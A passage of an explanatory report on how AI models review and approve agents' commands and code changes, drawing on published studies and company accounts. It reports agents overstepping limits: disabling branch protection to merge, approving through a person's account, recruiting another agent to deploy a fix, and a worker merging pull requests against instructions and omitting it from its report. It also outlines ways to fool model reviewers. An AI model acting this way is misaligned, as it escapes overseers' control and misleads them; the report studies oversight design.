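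Some errors remained even when a reviewer had understood the limits. In one run, the Codex reviewer rated 30 out-of-scope actions low for authorisation and medium for risk, but approved 16 of them. In its reasons, it usually mentioned that the action was small or reversible. Code that blocked every action with a low authorisation rating would have stopped all 16, though it might also have blocked some legitimate work. The added sentences came from the benchmark's own answers, so they were always correct and complete, which a real user's instructions often won't be.

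### When the command hides its effect

A reviewer that is given the limits may still be unable to predict what a command will do. For example, `make clean` runs whatever instructions the project's Makefile contains for it, and these could delete the source code instead of just temporary files.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces Caper, a system that first runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace. A model then reads a short report of what the command changed, which protected files it read and which connections it tried to open. If the model approves, the changes stay; otherwise, Caper restores the earlier state and tells the agent why.

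Caper's evaluation used 102 tasks in which a tool the user had asked the agent to run also destroyed a protected file. With Claude Code's auto mode, 62.7% of the tasks ended in harm, compared with 6.9% when Caper replaced the built-in reviewer. The 62.7% shows how much a reviewer misses if it lacks evidence about a command's effects. Both setups used the same OpenAI model as the reviewer, so the figure does not measure auto mode with Anthropic's own classifier.

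More caution could not replace that evidence. In a separate comparison, a reviewer without the report blocked 61.8% of harmless commands that looked identical to the harmful ones. With the report, it blocked 1.0%. But the isolated copy can't undo a message that has already left the machine, so the tests ran without network access. A malicious tool might also run harmlessly during the trial and do its damage later.

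### Model reviewers and people

People also approve many dangerous commands. In a study for Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research company gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

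The testers worked in a test environment, where a mistake would not harm their own projects, and people may do better when they can see what is at stake. Anthropic also has an interest in the result. In real use, Claude Code's users approve 97% of prompts for single actions but reject 39% of the plans that the agent submits. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

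The same experiment suggests how much a third participant would add. The testers refused six commands that auto mode allowed. Requiring approval from both for every command would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937, assuming that the testers paid as much attention when a model was also reviewing the commands. Authority separation for these commands would rise from two to three, as it does in Gemini's Default mode with the model reviewer, but the number of missed commands would fall only from 116 to 110.

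## Code reviewers that comment, rate risk or approve

A coding agent's changes usually go into a pull request, and many repositories block the merge until somebody other than the author approves it. Models now review many of these changes too. If a model finds nothing wrong, its verdict can be a comment for a person to read, a rating that determines whether a person has to review the change, or an approval that lets the change merge. The repository's settings determine how much authority the same verdict has.

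### From comment to approval

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, from March 2026, describes a reviewer that only comments. Several agents search each pull request for bugs, check the findings to remove false alarms, and rank the rest by severity. Approval remains "a human call". Anthropic used the system on nearly all its own pull requests, and the share that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. In one case it flagged a one-line change that would have broken a service's login, and the engineer fixed it before the merge. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect, but that figure doesn't measure how many bugs the system misses.

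GitHub's Copilot reviewer used to have the same limit. An earlier version of GitHub's *Using Copilot code review* stated that Copilot "always" left a comment, which did not count toward the approvals a repository requires. On 1 September 2026, GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* announced that every Copilot review now includes an assessment of whether the pull request is ready to approve. This assessment does not count toward the required approvals either, but an administrator can now let Copilot submit an actual approval, which counts as a colleague's would.

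These approvals are off by default. An enterprise can keep them off everywhere or leave the choice to its organisations, which can in turn leave it to individual repositories. A repository's administrators can limit them to certain file paths, for example documentation but not payment code. GitHub dismisses Copilot's approval if somebody then adds new commits, so an author can't get a harmless change approved and then add a harmful one. Copilot reviews the new version only on request, unless automatic reviews of new commits are turned on for the repository.

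If a repository requires one approval, Copilot's alone can be enough. To have people review sensitive code, a project can use the rule described in GitHub's *Required reviewer rule is now generally available* (2026). It lets the project require approvals from specific teams for chosen files, such as two from the security team for any change to authentication.

Copilot also follows review instructions stored in the repository, and it reads them from the branch under review. GitHub says this lets developers test new instructions before merging them. But it also lets a pull request change the guidance for its own review. An author could remove a permission check and, in the same pull request, add an instruction to ignore missing permission checks. The author would then gain some revision authority over the reviewer before anyone had agreed to the new instruction. Excluding the instruction files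 from the paths that Copilot may approve should send such a change to a person.

A model can also have the power to block a change. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes a system in which up to seven specialised models review a change and report to a coordinating model, which approves or blocks it according to a written rubric. A single warning does not prevent approval, but any critical finding blocks the merge. Ordinary code, not a model, chooses how many reviewers to run, based on the size of the change and whether it touches security-sensitive files.

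Engineers at Cloudflare can force an approval by commenting "break glass", and they did so for 288 of 48,095 changes (0.6%) in the first month. This suggests that the system rarely blocked urgent changes without good reason, though some engineers may have made needless edits to get past it. The figure also does not measure bugs in the changes the system approved. Cloudflare does not yet consider the system a replacement for human review, because it lacks the history behind a design and cannot check every other system that a change affects.

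### How Vercel rates risk

Vercel, a web hosting company, uses a model's rating to decide whether a person has to approve a pull request. *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* describes a repository that holds the company's marketing site, documentation, sign-up pages and dashboards. The repository receives more than 400 pull requests a week, all of which used to need human approval.

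At Vercel, a Gemini model reads a pull request's changed lines, title and description. It returns quotations from the code, then its reasons, then a rating of "high" or "low". Vercel puts the quotations first so that the rating rests on the code rather than on the title. Changes to authentication, payments, data integrity, security and infrastructure should be rated high, while styling, tests, documentation, refactoring and features that are switched off should be rated low. Ordinary code then approves the low-risk changes and posts a warning on the others, which need a person's review.

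Fixed rules rule out automatic approval for some changes, whatever the model returns. A pull request with 100 or more changed files always counts as high-risk, and changes to files with designated owners always need human review. First-time contributors and other untrusted authors never get automatic approval. If the model fails or returns an invalid answer, the change goes to a person. These rules can only add review, like the minimum approval level in the onboarding pipeline.

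Vercel tuned the model to err towards needless reviews rather than missed risks, which is a choice of threshold, as with the calls to students. Even so, the model rated only 92% of security changes and 93% of data-integrity changes as high risk. If 20 of the 400 weekly pull requests concerned security, one or two would be rated low risk each week and could merge without human review unless a fixed rule or a cautious author sent them to a colleague.

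An attacker who manipulated the model could get a high-risk change rated "low". This is more dangerous than the worst case Vercel describes, in which one low-risk change is approved. Limiting the model to two answers keeps it from doing anything else, but "low" is one of those answers, so only the fixed rules would stop this attack.

### What changed after the rollout

Vercel introduced the system in three phases. The model first rated changes without affecting them, then posted its ratings for engineers to dispute, and finally its low-risk ratings began to trigger approvals. Vercel had decided beforehand to end the experiment if developers reverted more than 5.1% of changes, three times the usual share.

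| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average time from ready for review to merge | 29 hours | 10.9 hours |
| Rollbacks of deployed software per week | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| Pull requests per reviewer per week | 13 | just over 5 |
| Wait for a first review, large high-risk changes | 24.7 hours | 9.0 hours |
| High-risk changes with a "rubber-stamp" approval | 12.4% | 11.9% |
| High-risk changes on which reviewers raised a security concern | 6.3% | 27.2% |

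Developers reverted none of the 671 low-risk changes that merged without human review, compared with 2 of the 513 low-risk changes that people reviewed. Vercel calls the reviewed changes a control group, but it did not assign changes to the groups at random. Developers could still ask for a review, and may have asked more often when they were unsure.

Reverts are also too rare for the comparison to detect a small difference. If both groups had a true revert rate of 0.39%, there would be about a 7% chance of seeing no reverts among 671 changes. The result makes a revert rate much above 0.6% unlikely for the unreviewed changes. The revert rate leaves out bugs that developers fixed with a further change or that nobody has noticed.

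Vercel presents the 58% as a share of all pull requests in the repository, but unless it comes from another period, it covers only the low-risk ones, and the share of all pull requests must be smaller. The 671 unreviewed pull requests are 57% of the 1,184 low-risk ones. If they were 58% of all pull requests, the total would be only 1,157, fewer than the low-risk ones alone. Vercel is reporting on its own system, partly built with products it sells, and nobody outside the company appears to have checked the figures.

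### What human approval was adding

Before the experiment, people approved over half of the pull requests without leaving a comment, and 18% got a rubber-stamp approval in under five minutes. Vercel concludes that mandatory review was "already theater". This seems partly right for low-risk changes. Reviewers requested changes on only 0.9% of them, and at that rate would have objected to about six of the 671 that merged without human review.

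An approval without a comment can follow a careful reading that found nothing wrong. Chung and Hassan (2026) point out in *Collaborator or Assistant?* that a 30-second approval and a thorough review look the same in a repository's records. Programmers may also take more care when they expect a colleague to read their code, and a count of comments would not show that either.

A required approval is also meant to stop anyone from changing shared code alone. Someone who stole an engineer's account used to need a second person to approve the change, even if that person barely looked. At Vercel, the thief now needs only a low risk rating if the change avoids the protected files. Such attacks are too rare for a few months of revert rates to show whether this matters.

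In the one rollback that Vercel links to an incident, the model had correctly rated the change high-risk, but a person approved it anyway. This supports Vercel's low opinion of human review, but it is also a problem for Vercel's own design, which relies on people to review high-risk changes. Reviewers had less than half as many pull requests to read as before, yet they rubber-stamped high-risk changes almost as often. They raised security concerns much more often, though, so some may have used the extra time well.

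### How common automated merging is

Merges without a person were very rare in public repositories in 2025. Chung and Hassan studied 29,585 finished pull requests from five families of coding tools. With Copilot, Devin and Cursor, agents started at least 96% of the pull requests, but people did nearly all the merging. An automated account performed 54 merges, or 0.24% of the total.

In 33 of those 54 cases, a person had reviewed the change first, and the automated account only carried out the merge. The other 21, or 0.07% of the 29,585 pull requests, had no recorded review. Chung and Hassan treat this as an upper limit on merges that an agent decided, because a person may have set up a rule that merged the change once its tests passed.

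About 92% of the pull requests date from April to September 2025, a year before Copilot could approve them. The figures therefore reflect the practice before products offered the authority to approve, and they don't cover private company repositories such as Vercel's. Clinton mentions in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that Intercom, which makes customer-service software, automatically approves 19% of its pull requests.

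A merge by a person is also weak evidence that a person read the code. Of the pull requests from OpenAI's tools, 76.5% reached an outcome without a recorded review. The study would also have counted an agent's approval as human if the agent had used a person's account.

### The argument for replacing human review

*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, June 2026) argues that agents should take over most reviews. It presents no new data. Monperrus identifies the purposes of review as finding defects, enforcing style, spreading knowledge and keeping a team aware of changes, and argues that agents can do all of this at lower cost, for instance by writing an explanation of each change for the team.

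Monperrus then argues that having agents write code while people review it cannot last. Agents produce code faster than people can read it, so reviewers fall behind and start approving whatever looks plausible. Developers at large organisations already spend 10–15% of their working time on review. That time stays the same as agents improve, while the number of bugs that only a person would catch shrinks. Monperrus would still require human review of high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code, so the proposal is close to Vercel's practice. Much depends on how many bugs agents miss.

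*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested how well review agents find bugs in 1,000 pull requests from 98 open-source repositories. Each pull request had introduced a bug that people later confirmed. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the merge, and developers had found the other half afterwards. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, identified 79.6% of the bugs caught before the merge and 64.2% of those found afterwards among its five most serious findings, or 71.9% overall. An agent using Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, had found 47.7%, so newer models may well do better again.

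Together, people and the best agent would have caught 82.1% of the bugs, which is the 50% that people caught plus 64.2% of those they missed. Adding the agent to human review therefore gains 32 percentage points, while removing the people loses about 10. Both figures depend on how Yang and colleagues chose the bugs. They took equal numbers from before and after the merge, so the human rate is 50% by design. They also included only bugs that people eventually found, which leaves out any that only an agent would notice.

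The agents' performance fell by up to 25.5% on another 800 tasks from two large private repositories, where fewer bugs were visible from the changed lines alone. Yang and colleagues conclude that the evidence supports merging code without human involvement only for narrow changes with minor consequences.

#### Shared blind spots

A model reviewing code may overlook the same kinds of mistake that it tends to make when writing it. Monperrus acknowledges this and suggests using several independent agents, perhaps based on different models, along with models that specialise in security. The benchmark gives this only limited support. Yang and colleagues found no measurable benefit from using different models, as pooling reviews from three of them raised the share of bugs found by 2.5 points on average, compared with 3.5 points for pooling three reviews by a single model.

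One reason is that the same text can mislead different models. In a task from Selenium, a tool for testing websites, a code comment and the pull request's description both stated what a condition was supposed to do. The code did something else, but every model accepted it. Someone could deliberately write such a comment to sneak in a bug, and Monperrus concedes that no complete defence exists against instructions hidden in code.

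#### Accountability

Monperrus also acknowledges that legal and organisational rules usually assume that a named person made the decision. The paper proposes governing agents' approvals like other automated checks and reserving human review for changes that an agent flags as uncertain or risky. Vercel adds that compliance standards require changes to go through a consistent, documented process, not necessarily human review. A written risk rating may leave a better record than a click on "approve".

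A record of reasons doesn't settle who is accountable for a bad change. Chung and Hassan distinguish endorsing a change from being accountable for the code afterwards, and a team can be accountable for code that none of its members endorsed. That can work if the organisation decides in advance who is accountable for automatic approvals. Otherwise the author, the administrator who turned approvals on and the supplier of the model could each blame the others.

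#### Purposes outside the code

Suppose a company has promised to delete its customers' data after 30 days, and a pull request extends the retention period to 90. The code may have no bugs and pass every test, so only somebody who knows about the promise can see the problem. In an earlier guide to Copilot reviews, GitHub listed "Should we build this feature at all?" among the questions that still needed a developer.

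Monperrus replies that teams should settle such questions in requirements and design documents, before anyone writes code, and that reviewers mostly comment on surface defects anyway. This is reasonable if the documents exist and the reviewing agent can read them. Monperrus would keep human review for changes that depend on requirements no agent has seen, but these changes can be hard to recognise. A new sentence on a sign-up page could pass for a minor interface edit and get a low risk rating, even if it changes what customers agree to.

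### How model reviews influence people

A comment or assessment with no formal weight can still affect the result if reviewers rely on it. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested this with 29 developers, who wrote 72 reviews of small programs containing planted faults. Each developer was asked to review three different programs: one without help, one starting from a review by ChatGPT (then based on GPT-4), and one starting from a list of every planted fault, presented as a model's work. Only 18 completed all three reviews.

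When developers started from ChatGPT's review, they kept 89% of the issues it raised and mostly commented on the places it had pointed out. ChatGPT had found 42% of the planted faults on average, and the developers' final reviews contained a median of 50%, so the developers added little to what it had found. Reviews written without help also contained a median of 50%. With ChatGPT's review, developers reported more minor issues but no additional serious ones, and they saved no time.

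When developers started from the complete list, they usually reported every fault. Relying on a model is therefore harmless when it misses nothing, and becomes more dangerous the more bugs it misses. This also casts some doubt on the 82.1% that people and agents would catch together in the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, because that figure assumes that people search independently. If they read the agent's review first, they might stop looking for the bugs that only they would have found.

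Tufano and colleagues recommend showing the model's review only after the person has finished. But developers in a field experiment at the Swedish company WirelessCar generally preferred to see the model's review first, depending on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was (*Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance*, 2025). A developer surveyed for *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) worried that colleagues would assume "if any other issue exists, the bot would have written it".

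The experiment by Tufano and colleagues was small and used an old model, and there seems to be no controlled study of risk labels like Vercel's. The closest evidence comes from *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026), in which developers reviewed code with randomly assigned labels for the author's rank and AI use. Only the rank label affected their ratings. A label can therefore sway a review even when it doesn't describe the code, so "low risk" or "ready to approve" plausibly would too. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) still lists over-reliance on automation and reviewer fatigue among the subjects that need controlled studies.

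### Fixed checks, models and people at Anthropic

By August 2026, Anthropic had gone beyond the comment-only reviewer it announced in March. Clinton, the company's deputy chief information security officer, reports that Claude writes about 80% of the merged code and that an internal agent does more than half of the merges. Clinton says engineers "own" final approval, but also describes automated approvals, a sample of which people review later. For those changes, people seem to be responsible for the process rather than for each decision.

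Anthropic divides its code by risk, and some codebases always require human approval. Several agents review each pull request, each covering one narrow subject, and conventional scanners post their own findings. Another set of tests checks rules that must always hold, such as a ban on one user reading another's data, and triggers additional manual reviews. The company estimates that these automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai site.

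Clinton argues that the narrow agents don't share blind spots. Separate instructions may well help each agent concentrate, but the Selenium example suggests that agents can fail together when they read the same misleading text. The scanners and the human samples are more independent because they don't rely on a model's reading of the code.

New reviewing agents start in "shadow mode", in which they post comments for people to approve. Anthropic's security team also tries to get malicious changes past them. An agent gains authority only after it has earned trust. Similarly, Vercel's model rated changes for weeks before its ratings had any effect.

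Once an agent can approve changes, Anthropic logs each approval with its reasons, and people review a sample weighted towards risky changes. Clinton does not give the sample's size. If an agent made 1,000 approvals, five of them bad, a random 5% sample would have about a 23% chance of including at least one of the five (1 − 0.95⁵). Weighting by risk improves the odds if the risk ratings are right. Reviewers can find a bad change only after the merge, so their review helps with recovery but cannot prevent the damage.

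Limits on one agent can also fail if it can ask another agent for help. Anthropic has an agent that investigates incidents and may read logs, write documents and post in company channels, but cannot deploy a fix. After a model upgrade, it used Slack to ask another Claude agent, which could write code, to push a fix. A human review stopped the change. Clinton concludes that an agent's permissions must account for every other agent it can reach.

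## Approvals given by agents through a person's account

Clinton recommends giving every agent its own single-purpose account, with only the permissions that purpose requires. At Bashi AI, a London startup whose software helps credit funds assess borrowers, agents had no accounts of their own and wrote, approved and merged code through the accounts of the three people on the engineering team.

In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) examined the 786 pull requests that Bashi merged from 21 July to 16 October 2026. Agents had a part in about 84% of them, judging by explicit markers or by inference. Manji compared GitHub's records with saved transcripts of agent sessions, which cover the period from 14 September. The evidence comes from one company. Manji is its technical lead, directed many of the agents, chose which incidents to record and wrote the paper with an AI model's help.

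The lead ran many Claude Code sessions at once, all through one GitHub login. One session reviewed the engineers' pull requests and submitted approvals, while another merged pull requests. That login could also change the settings that protect the repository.

Bashi was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, which examines how a company protects its clients' data. The audit's criteria require a company to authorise, test and approve changes, but they don't require a second person to review them. Bashi chose to use approval by someone other than the author as evidence that it met the criteria.

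### Recomputing the merge rule

Bashi's rule applied to two branches, or lines of development: main, which holds the shared code, and production, which holds the released version. Manji did not assume that GitHub had enforced the rule, and instead checked the records of each merge for two things:

1. An account other than the author's had approved the exact version that went in, before the merge, and the approval still stood.
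2. The latest run of the required test on that same version had started, finished and passed before the merge.

Suppose an engineer approves a change at 10:00, the author adds a line at 10:05, the test passes on the new version at 10:15, and the merge follows at 10:20. The pull request has an approval and a passing test, but it breaks the rule because the engineer approved the version without the added line. Such cases are common. From 28 September, GitHub dismissed approvals on 84 of Bashi's 332 pull requests because the code had changed since the review.

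| Period and destination | Merges | Met the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up, to 27 September | 391 | 103 |
| Transition, 28 September to 2 October | 59 | 41 |
| Enforced, from 3 October, into main | 263 | 263 |
| Enforced, into other branches | 10 | 4 |

These figures leave out pull requests from a bot that updates dependencies. During the set-up period, the test nearly always passed, but administrators could still merge without an approval, and most merges had none. The whole check took roughly a thousand read-only requests to GitHub, so a team could run it on a schedule.

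### Why the records cannot show who decided

All 263 merges into main from 3 October met the rule, but 71 of them (27%) had only an approval from the lead's account, and agent sessions had submitted all of those approvals. In 57 of the 71, the change also had markers showing that an agent had helped write the code. GitHub still showed one engineer approving another's work, whereas it shows an approval by Copilot under Copilot's name.

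Manji had made some of these decisions personally and had a session pass them on. Manji had left others to sessions with instructions to review the code critically. GitHub stores the same details in both cases: the account, the version, the verdict and the time. The transcripts show which session issued the command and what it wrote about the code beforehand, but not whether Manji had read the change. Manji kept no list of which decisions were made personally, and nobody can reconstruct one now.

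Some of the 71 approvals may have followed a careful reading, so they do not prove that 71 human decisions were missing. Chung and Hassan faced the same limit with the logs of public repositories, and Manji could not overcome it even with private transcripts and first-hand knowledge of the work.

The other 192 merges rested on the engineers' approvals. Those may not have been human decisions either, and Manji had no transcripts from the engineers' machines to check. In a short survey, one engineer described using review agents that read the changes, run the tests and draft the review. The engineer then checks their findings and decides what to post. Asked whether they had read and understood every changed line of agents' pull requests, the two engineers rated their agreement 3 and 4 out of 5. These are only two answers, from people who report to Manji.

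Both engineers said review mattered most when they tested a change against something outside the code, such as real data or boundary values. In one case, a test that had passed in the automated checks failed three of the five times an engineer ran it.

The same engineer approved two pull requests on the condition that somebody fix a misleading figure. GitHub counted both as ordinary approvals, and the lead's account merged both without the fix. Manji recommends putting such conditions in a request for changes, which blocks the merge. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, though, anyone with write access can dismiss a blocking review if the reviewer is unavailable, unless the repository restricts who can dismiss reviews. An agent with write access could therefore remove the condition.

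By 16 October, 43 of the 71 merges had reached production. Manji expects an auditor to assume that the technical lead personally approved the merges, and plans to disclose how agents submitted the approvals. No auditor has assessed the evidence yet.

### Merges that lacked the evidence

Eighteen merges in the transition period failed the test, 17 of them into main or production. Agents made most of these merges possible by turning off the protection. On 29 September, a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one pull request and restored the setting ten seconds later. From the next day, during a recorded emergency change, the merge script lifted the rule for administrators before each merge and restored it afterwards. Thirteen of the 17 merges got an approval later, and four never did.

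These were deliberate exceptions, and an auditor would treat a later approval under a recorded emergency procedure differently from no approval. But GitHub's settings page shows only the current settings, so anyone who looked a minute after each merge would have found the protection in place. Bashi's GitHub plan did not include API access to the organisation's audit log, so Manji had to work out the history from the transcripts and a change log that agents had helped to write.

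The change log was wrong about four merges on 1 October. A test had failed, and a person or program had rerun it. The merge script then read a summary of the pull request's status instead of the required test's result, treated everything as passed, and merged. Three of the four pull requests had a failed run, and the fourth had no run that started before the merge. GitHub would normally have blocked them, but enforcement was off, so the script was the only check. The script now reads the required test's result on the latest version.

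Reading the right test does not always show that the work passed it. GitHub lets any person or program with write access set the result of a status check, unless the repository accepts that result only from a chosen app. GitHub also accepts a required check that ends as "skipped" or "neutral". As far as Manji reports, neither weakness affected Bashi's results, but an agent with write access could use the first to mark its own work as tested.

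#### Seven merges in 58 seconds

On 14 October, an engineer approved eight pull requests within ten minutes. Agents had prepared them as a stack for a redesign, with the bottom one based on main and each of the others based on the branch of the one below. After the approvals, an agent merged the upper seven with one command, from the top down, in 58 seconds.

Each merge changed the pull request beneath it, so for six of the seven, the approval was for an older version by the time the agent merged. Tests on the new versions did not start until 8 to 11 minutes after the merges, and all six passed. GitHub did not block any of the merges because branch protection covered only the main and production branches.

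The combined change, 1,325 lines in 56 files, still had to be merged into main through the bottom pull request. GitHub dismissed that pull request's outdated approval, the engineer approved the new version, and the test passed before the merge. Bashi's rule allowed this procedure, and checking only the combined change is a reasonable design. But the history is misleading because it shows the technical lead merging seven changes in under a minute, six of them on outdated approvals. The records also can't show whether the engineer read the combined change as closely as its parts.

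#### Instructions that did not hold

The clearest case of an agent exceeding its task came earlier, on 19 August. A worker, which is an agent that another session starts for one step, was explicitly told to research and report but take no action. It merged two pull requests and opened a replacement for a third. It left this out of its report, and the team found out from a routine query.

The team often responded to mistakes by writing a standing correction in a file for later sessions to read. Of 45 corrections written between 21 September and 8 October, a mechanism fully enforced three and partly enforced seven. The other 35 were only text, which has no effect on a session that never receives the file. A model helped sort the corrections and no second person checked the sorting, so the exact split is uncertain.

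Since 3 October, GitHub has blocked unapproved merges into main, regardless of an agent's instructions. An agent session instructed not to merge can still merge an approved pull request, because the lead's login permits it.

### Agents that could change the rule

Agent sessions made every change to the protection settings recorded in the transcripts, though the transcripts would not show changes made on GitHub's website. On 25 September, one session extended the merge rule to administrators. About an hour later, another session lifted it, merged nine pull requests with its workers, and then restored it. The sessions therefore had the authority to revise the rule that was supposed to limit them.

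Agents kept that authority after 3 October. The transcripts show no later suspension of the approval or test requirement, but agents kept switching a lesser setting, which requires a branch to be up to date with main before it merges. The lead's login could still suspend the other requirements. A single session could therefore turn off the protection, merge any change into main, and turn the protection back on, so it remained a sufficient group in the terms Chen and colleagues use for coding agents.

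The 263 compliant merges show that no session used this power on main in those two weeks, but not that the gate could have stopped a session that tried. GitHub's default is weaker still, because branch protection doesn't apply to administrators unless someone enables it for them.

### Separate accounts and rules that count only people

Manji proposes that each agent role get its own identity. GitHub already does something similar for Copilot. GitHub's *Audit log events for agents* explains that the log marks each agent action as such and names the session and the person who started it. Enterprise owners can view the past 180 days of this activity. The log would show whether a person or an agent submitted an approval, but the person who started the session may not have made the decision.

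Giving an agent its own account doesn't stop it from approving pull requests, because on GitHub the permission to open them also allows an account to submit reviews. Smith (2026), in *GitHub Narrows App Permissions to Pull Teams Off Classic PATs*, reports that GitHub released narrower permissions for apps on 13 October, but Manji, writing a few days later, still describes opening and reviewing as one permission. The rule that counts approvals therefore has to exclude approvals from agents.

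A team can list only people in a code-owners file, which assigns files to the accounts responsible for them, and require an owner's approval for every merge. Agents could still comment and review, but their approvals would not satisfy the rule. GitHub's *About code owners* notes that anyone with write access can edit this file, so the file needs an owner too. GitHub reads the list from the branch that will receive the change, so a pull request can't remove its own reviewers. It can, however, change the instructions that Copilot follows when reviewing it.

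Errors in the list can weaken the gate without any warning at merge time. GitHub skips a line with invalid syntax and assigns no owner if the named account doesn't exist or lacks write access. Files without an owner need only an ordinary approval, which an agent could give.

The list also contains accounts, so it keeps agents out only if they can't use those accounts. If Bashi had named its technical lead as the owner of all the code but let the sessions keep the lead's login, the 71 approvals would still have counted.

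#### One person behind two accounts

Separate accounts for agents could also create a new gap in review. The lead's account had opened the pull requests for 185 of the 263 merges into main, so an engineer had to approve them. If agents had opened them under their own names, the lead could have told an agent what to write and then approved the result, and GitHub would have shown two parties even though only one person was involved.

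According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, a person who asks Copilot, GitHub's own coding agent, for a change can approve it, but that approval does not count towards the required number of approvals. A team that uses another company's agent would have to set up an equivalent rule.

Under another GitHub option, someone other than the person who made the latest push must approve it. It might have rejected some of the 71 approvals, because the lead's account had also pushed the final update to the branch. Manji has not tested whether GitHub treats such an update as a push that needs review.

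#### Settings and credentials out of reach

Manji would let agents open, push to and merge pull requests but reserve the protection settings for people. A script could then not set the number of required approvals to zero. In an emergency, a person would have to lift the approval requirement, which would take longer, but the decision would be recorded under the name of someone entitled to make it.

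Approval credentials would also have to stay with people. An agent's note that "the lead agreed" is not independent evidence, because the agent can write it whether or not it is true. The same applies to a session number that an agent adds to its own review. The decision has to come through a channel that no agent can use.

This uses up some of the time that the agents saved. Sessions submitted 86 approvals of colleagues' pull requests through the lead's account in about 2.7 weeks, or 32 a week. At ten minutes each, the lead would spend more than five hours a week on them. The lead could also click "approve" without reading anything, as reviewers at Vercel sometimes did, but the record would then at least be correct about who approved the pull request.

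Three days after the study ended, Bashi's agents were still using the lead's account and the stack branches were still unprotected. The company planned to introduce separate identities before its audit, so its experience shows the problem but does not test the remedy. Anthropic's incident agent, which asked another agent to push a fix, had its own account.

### Tying an approval to what the reviewer saw

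Even an approval that certainly came from a person may not show what that person looked at. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes storing each approval with the version of the policy in force and the evidence the reviewer received, such as the changed lines and test results. The system keeps these records in an append-only ledger.

A separate program, the adapter, holds the only credential for the irreversible action, such as a merge. An agent has to ask the adapter to act, and the adapter refuses unless four conditions hold:

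1. The workflow passed through the required approval step on the route it actually took.
2. The decision used the policy version and the ledger state that the system fixed at the start.
3. The content about to go in is identical to the content approved. The adapter compares hashes, short codes computed from the content that change if it changes.
4. If the decision reuses an earlier approval, the circumstances match and the reviewer's authority is still valid. If an automatic rule made the decision, the rule's own checks passed. A reused approval also needs a new record.

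At Bashi, the third condition would have stopped the six stack merges with outdated approvals if the company had put those merges under the system. The second condition would not have stopped the script that set the required approvals to zero if an agent could still edit the policy before starting a merge, but the ledger would have recorded which version of the policy applied.

The design also lets a team delegate openly, by writing a rule that allows a session to approve certain changes. The ledger would then record an automated decision instead of a human one. But if a session could log in to the review page as the technical lead, the ledger would contain the same misleading approval as GitHub's records. Bindschaedler and colleagues assume that agents can't access the merge credential and leave it to each organisation to ensure this. They note that coding agents can typically access the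 user's credentials when they run commands.

#### What the experiments tested

In the first experiment, a program checked 999 artificial workflow plans for missing, wrong or incomplete approval steps. It accepted every sound plan and rejected every faulty one. The researchers had generated both the plans and the faults, so the experiment tested the checking algorithm, not whether an agent could get around the system.

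They then reconstructed records from 271,035 past decisions about agents' pull requests, machine translations and writing suggestions. In all 252,386 cases where the data included the content, the recomputed hash matched the stored one. They also simulated how many reviews the system could skip by reusing identical earlier decisions and applying automatic rules.

| Decisions | Skipped by reuse alone | Skipped by reuse and rules | Skipped cases that differed from the human decision |
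|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 0.9% | 8.5% | About 1% |
| Translations | 16.8% | 25.0% | About 42% |
| Writing suggestions | 72.0% | 72.0% (no rule) | About 38% |

Reuse saved almost no work on pull requests because the same change with the same test results rarely occurs twice. Most of the savings there came from a rule that skipped review for pull requests that changed only documentation.

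The translation rule did much worse. It skipped short passages that had passed terminology and structure checks, and in about 63% of the additional cases it skipped, the outcome differed from the human's decision. People had often smoothed awkward sentences or reordered phrases, which the checks didn't cover. Because each record included the rule behind the decision, the researchers could trace the extra disagreements to this rule. These disagreements weren't necessarily mistakes, since some of the edits may have been matters of taste.

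The public data included no proof of the reviewers' authority, so the researchers invented it to test that part of the fourth condition. They also did not run the system in a live repository or compare it with GitHub's branch protection. A valid record shows that a decision satisfied the policy, but the decision may still be wrong.
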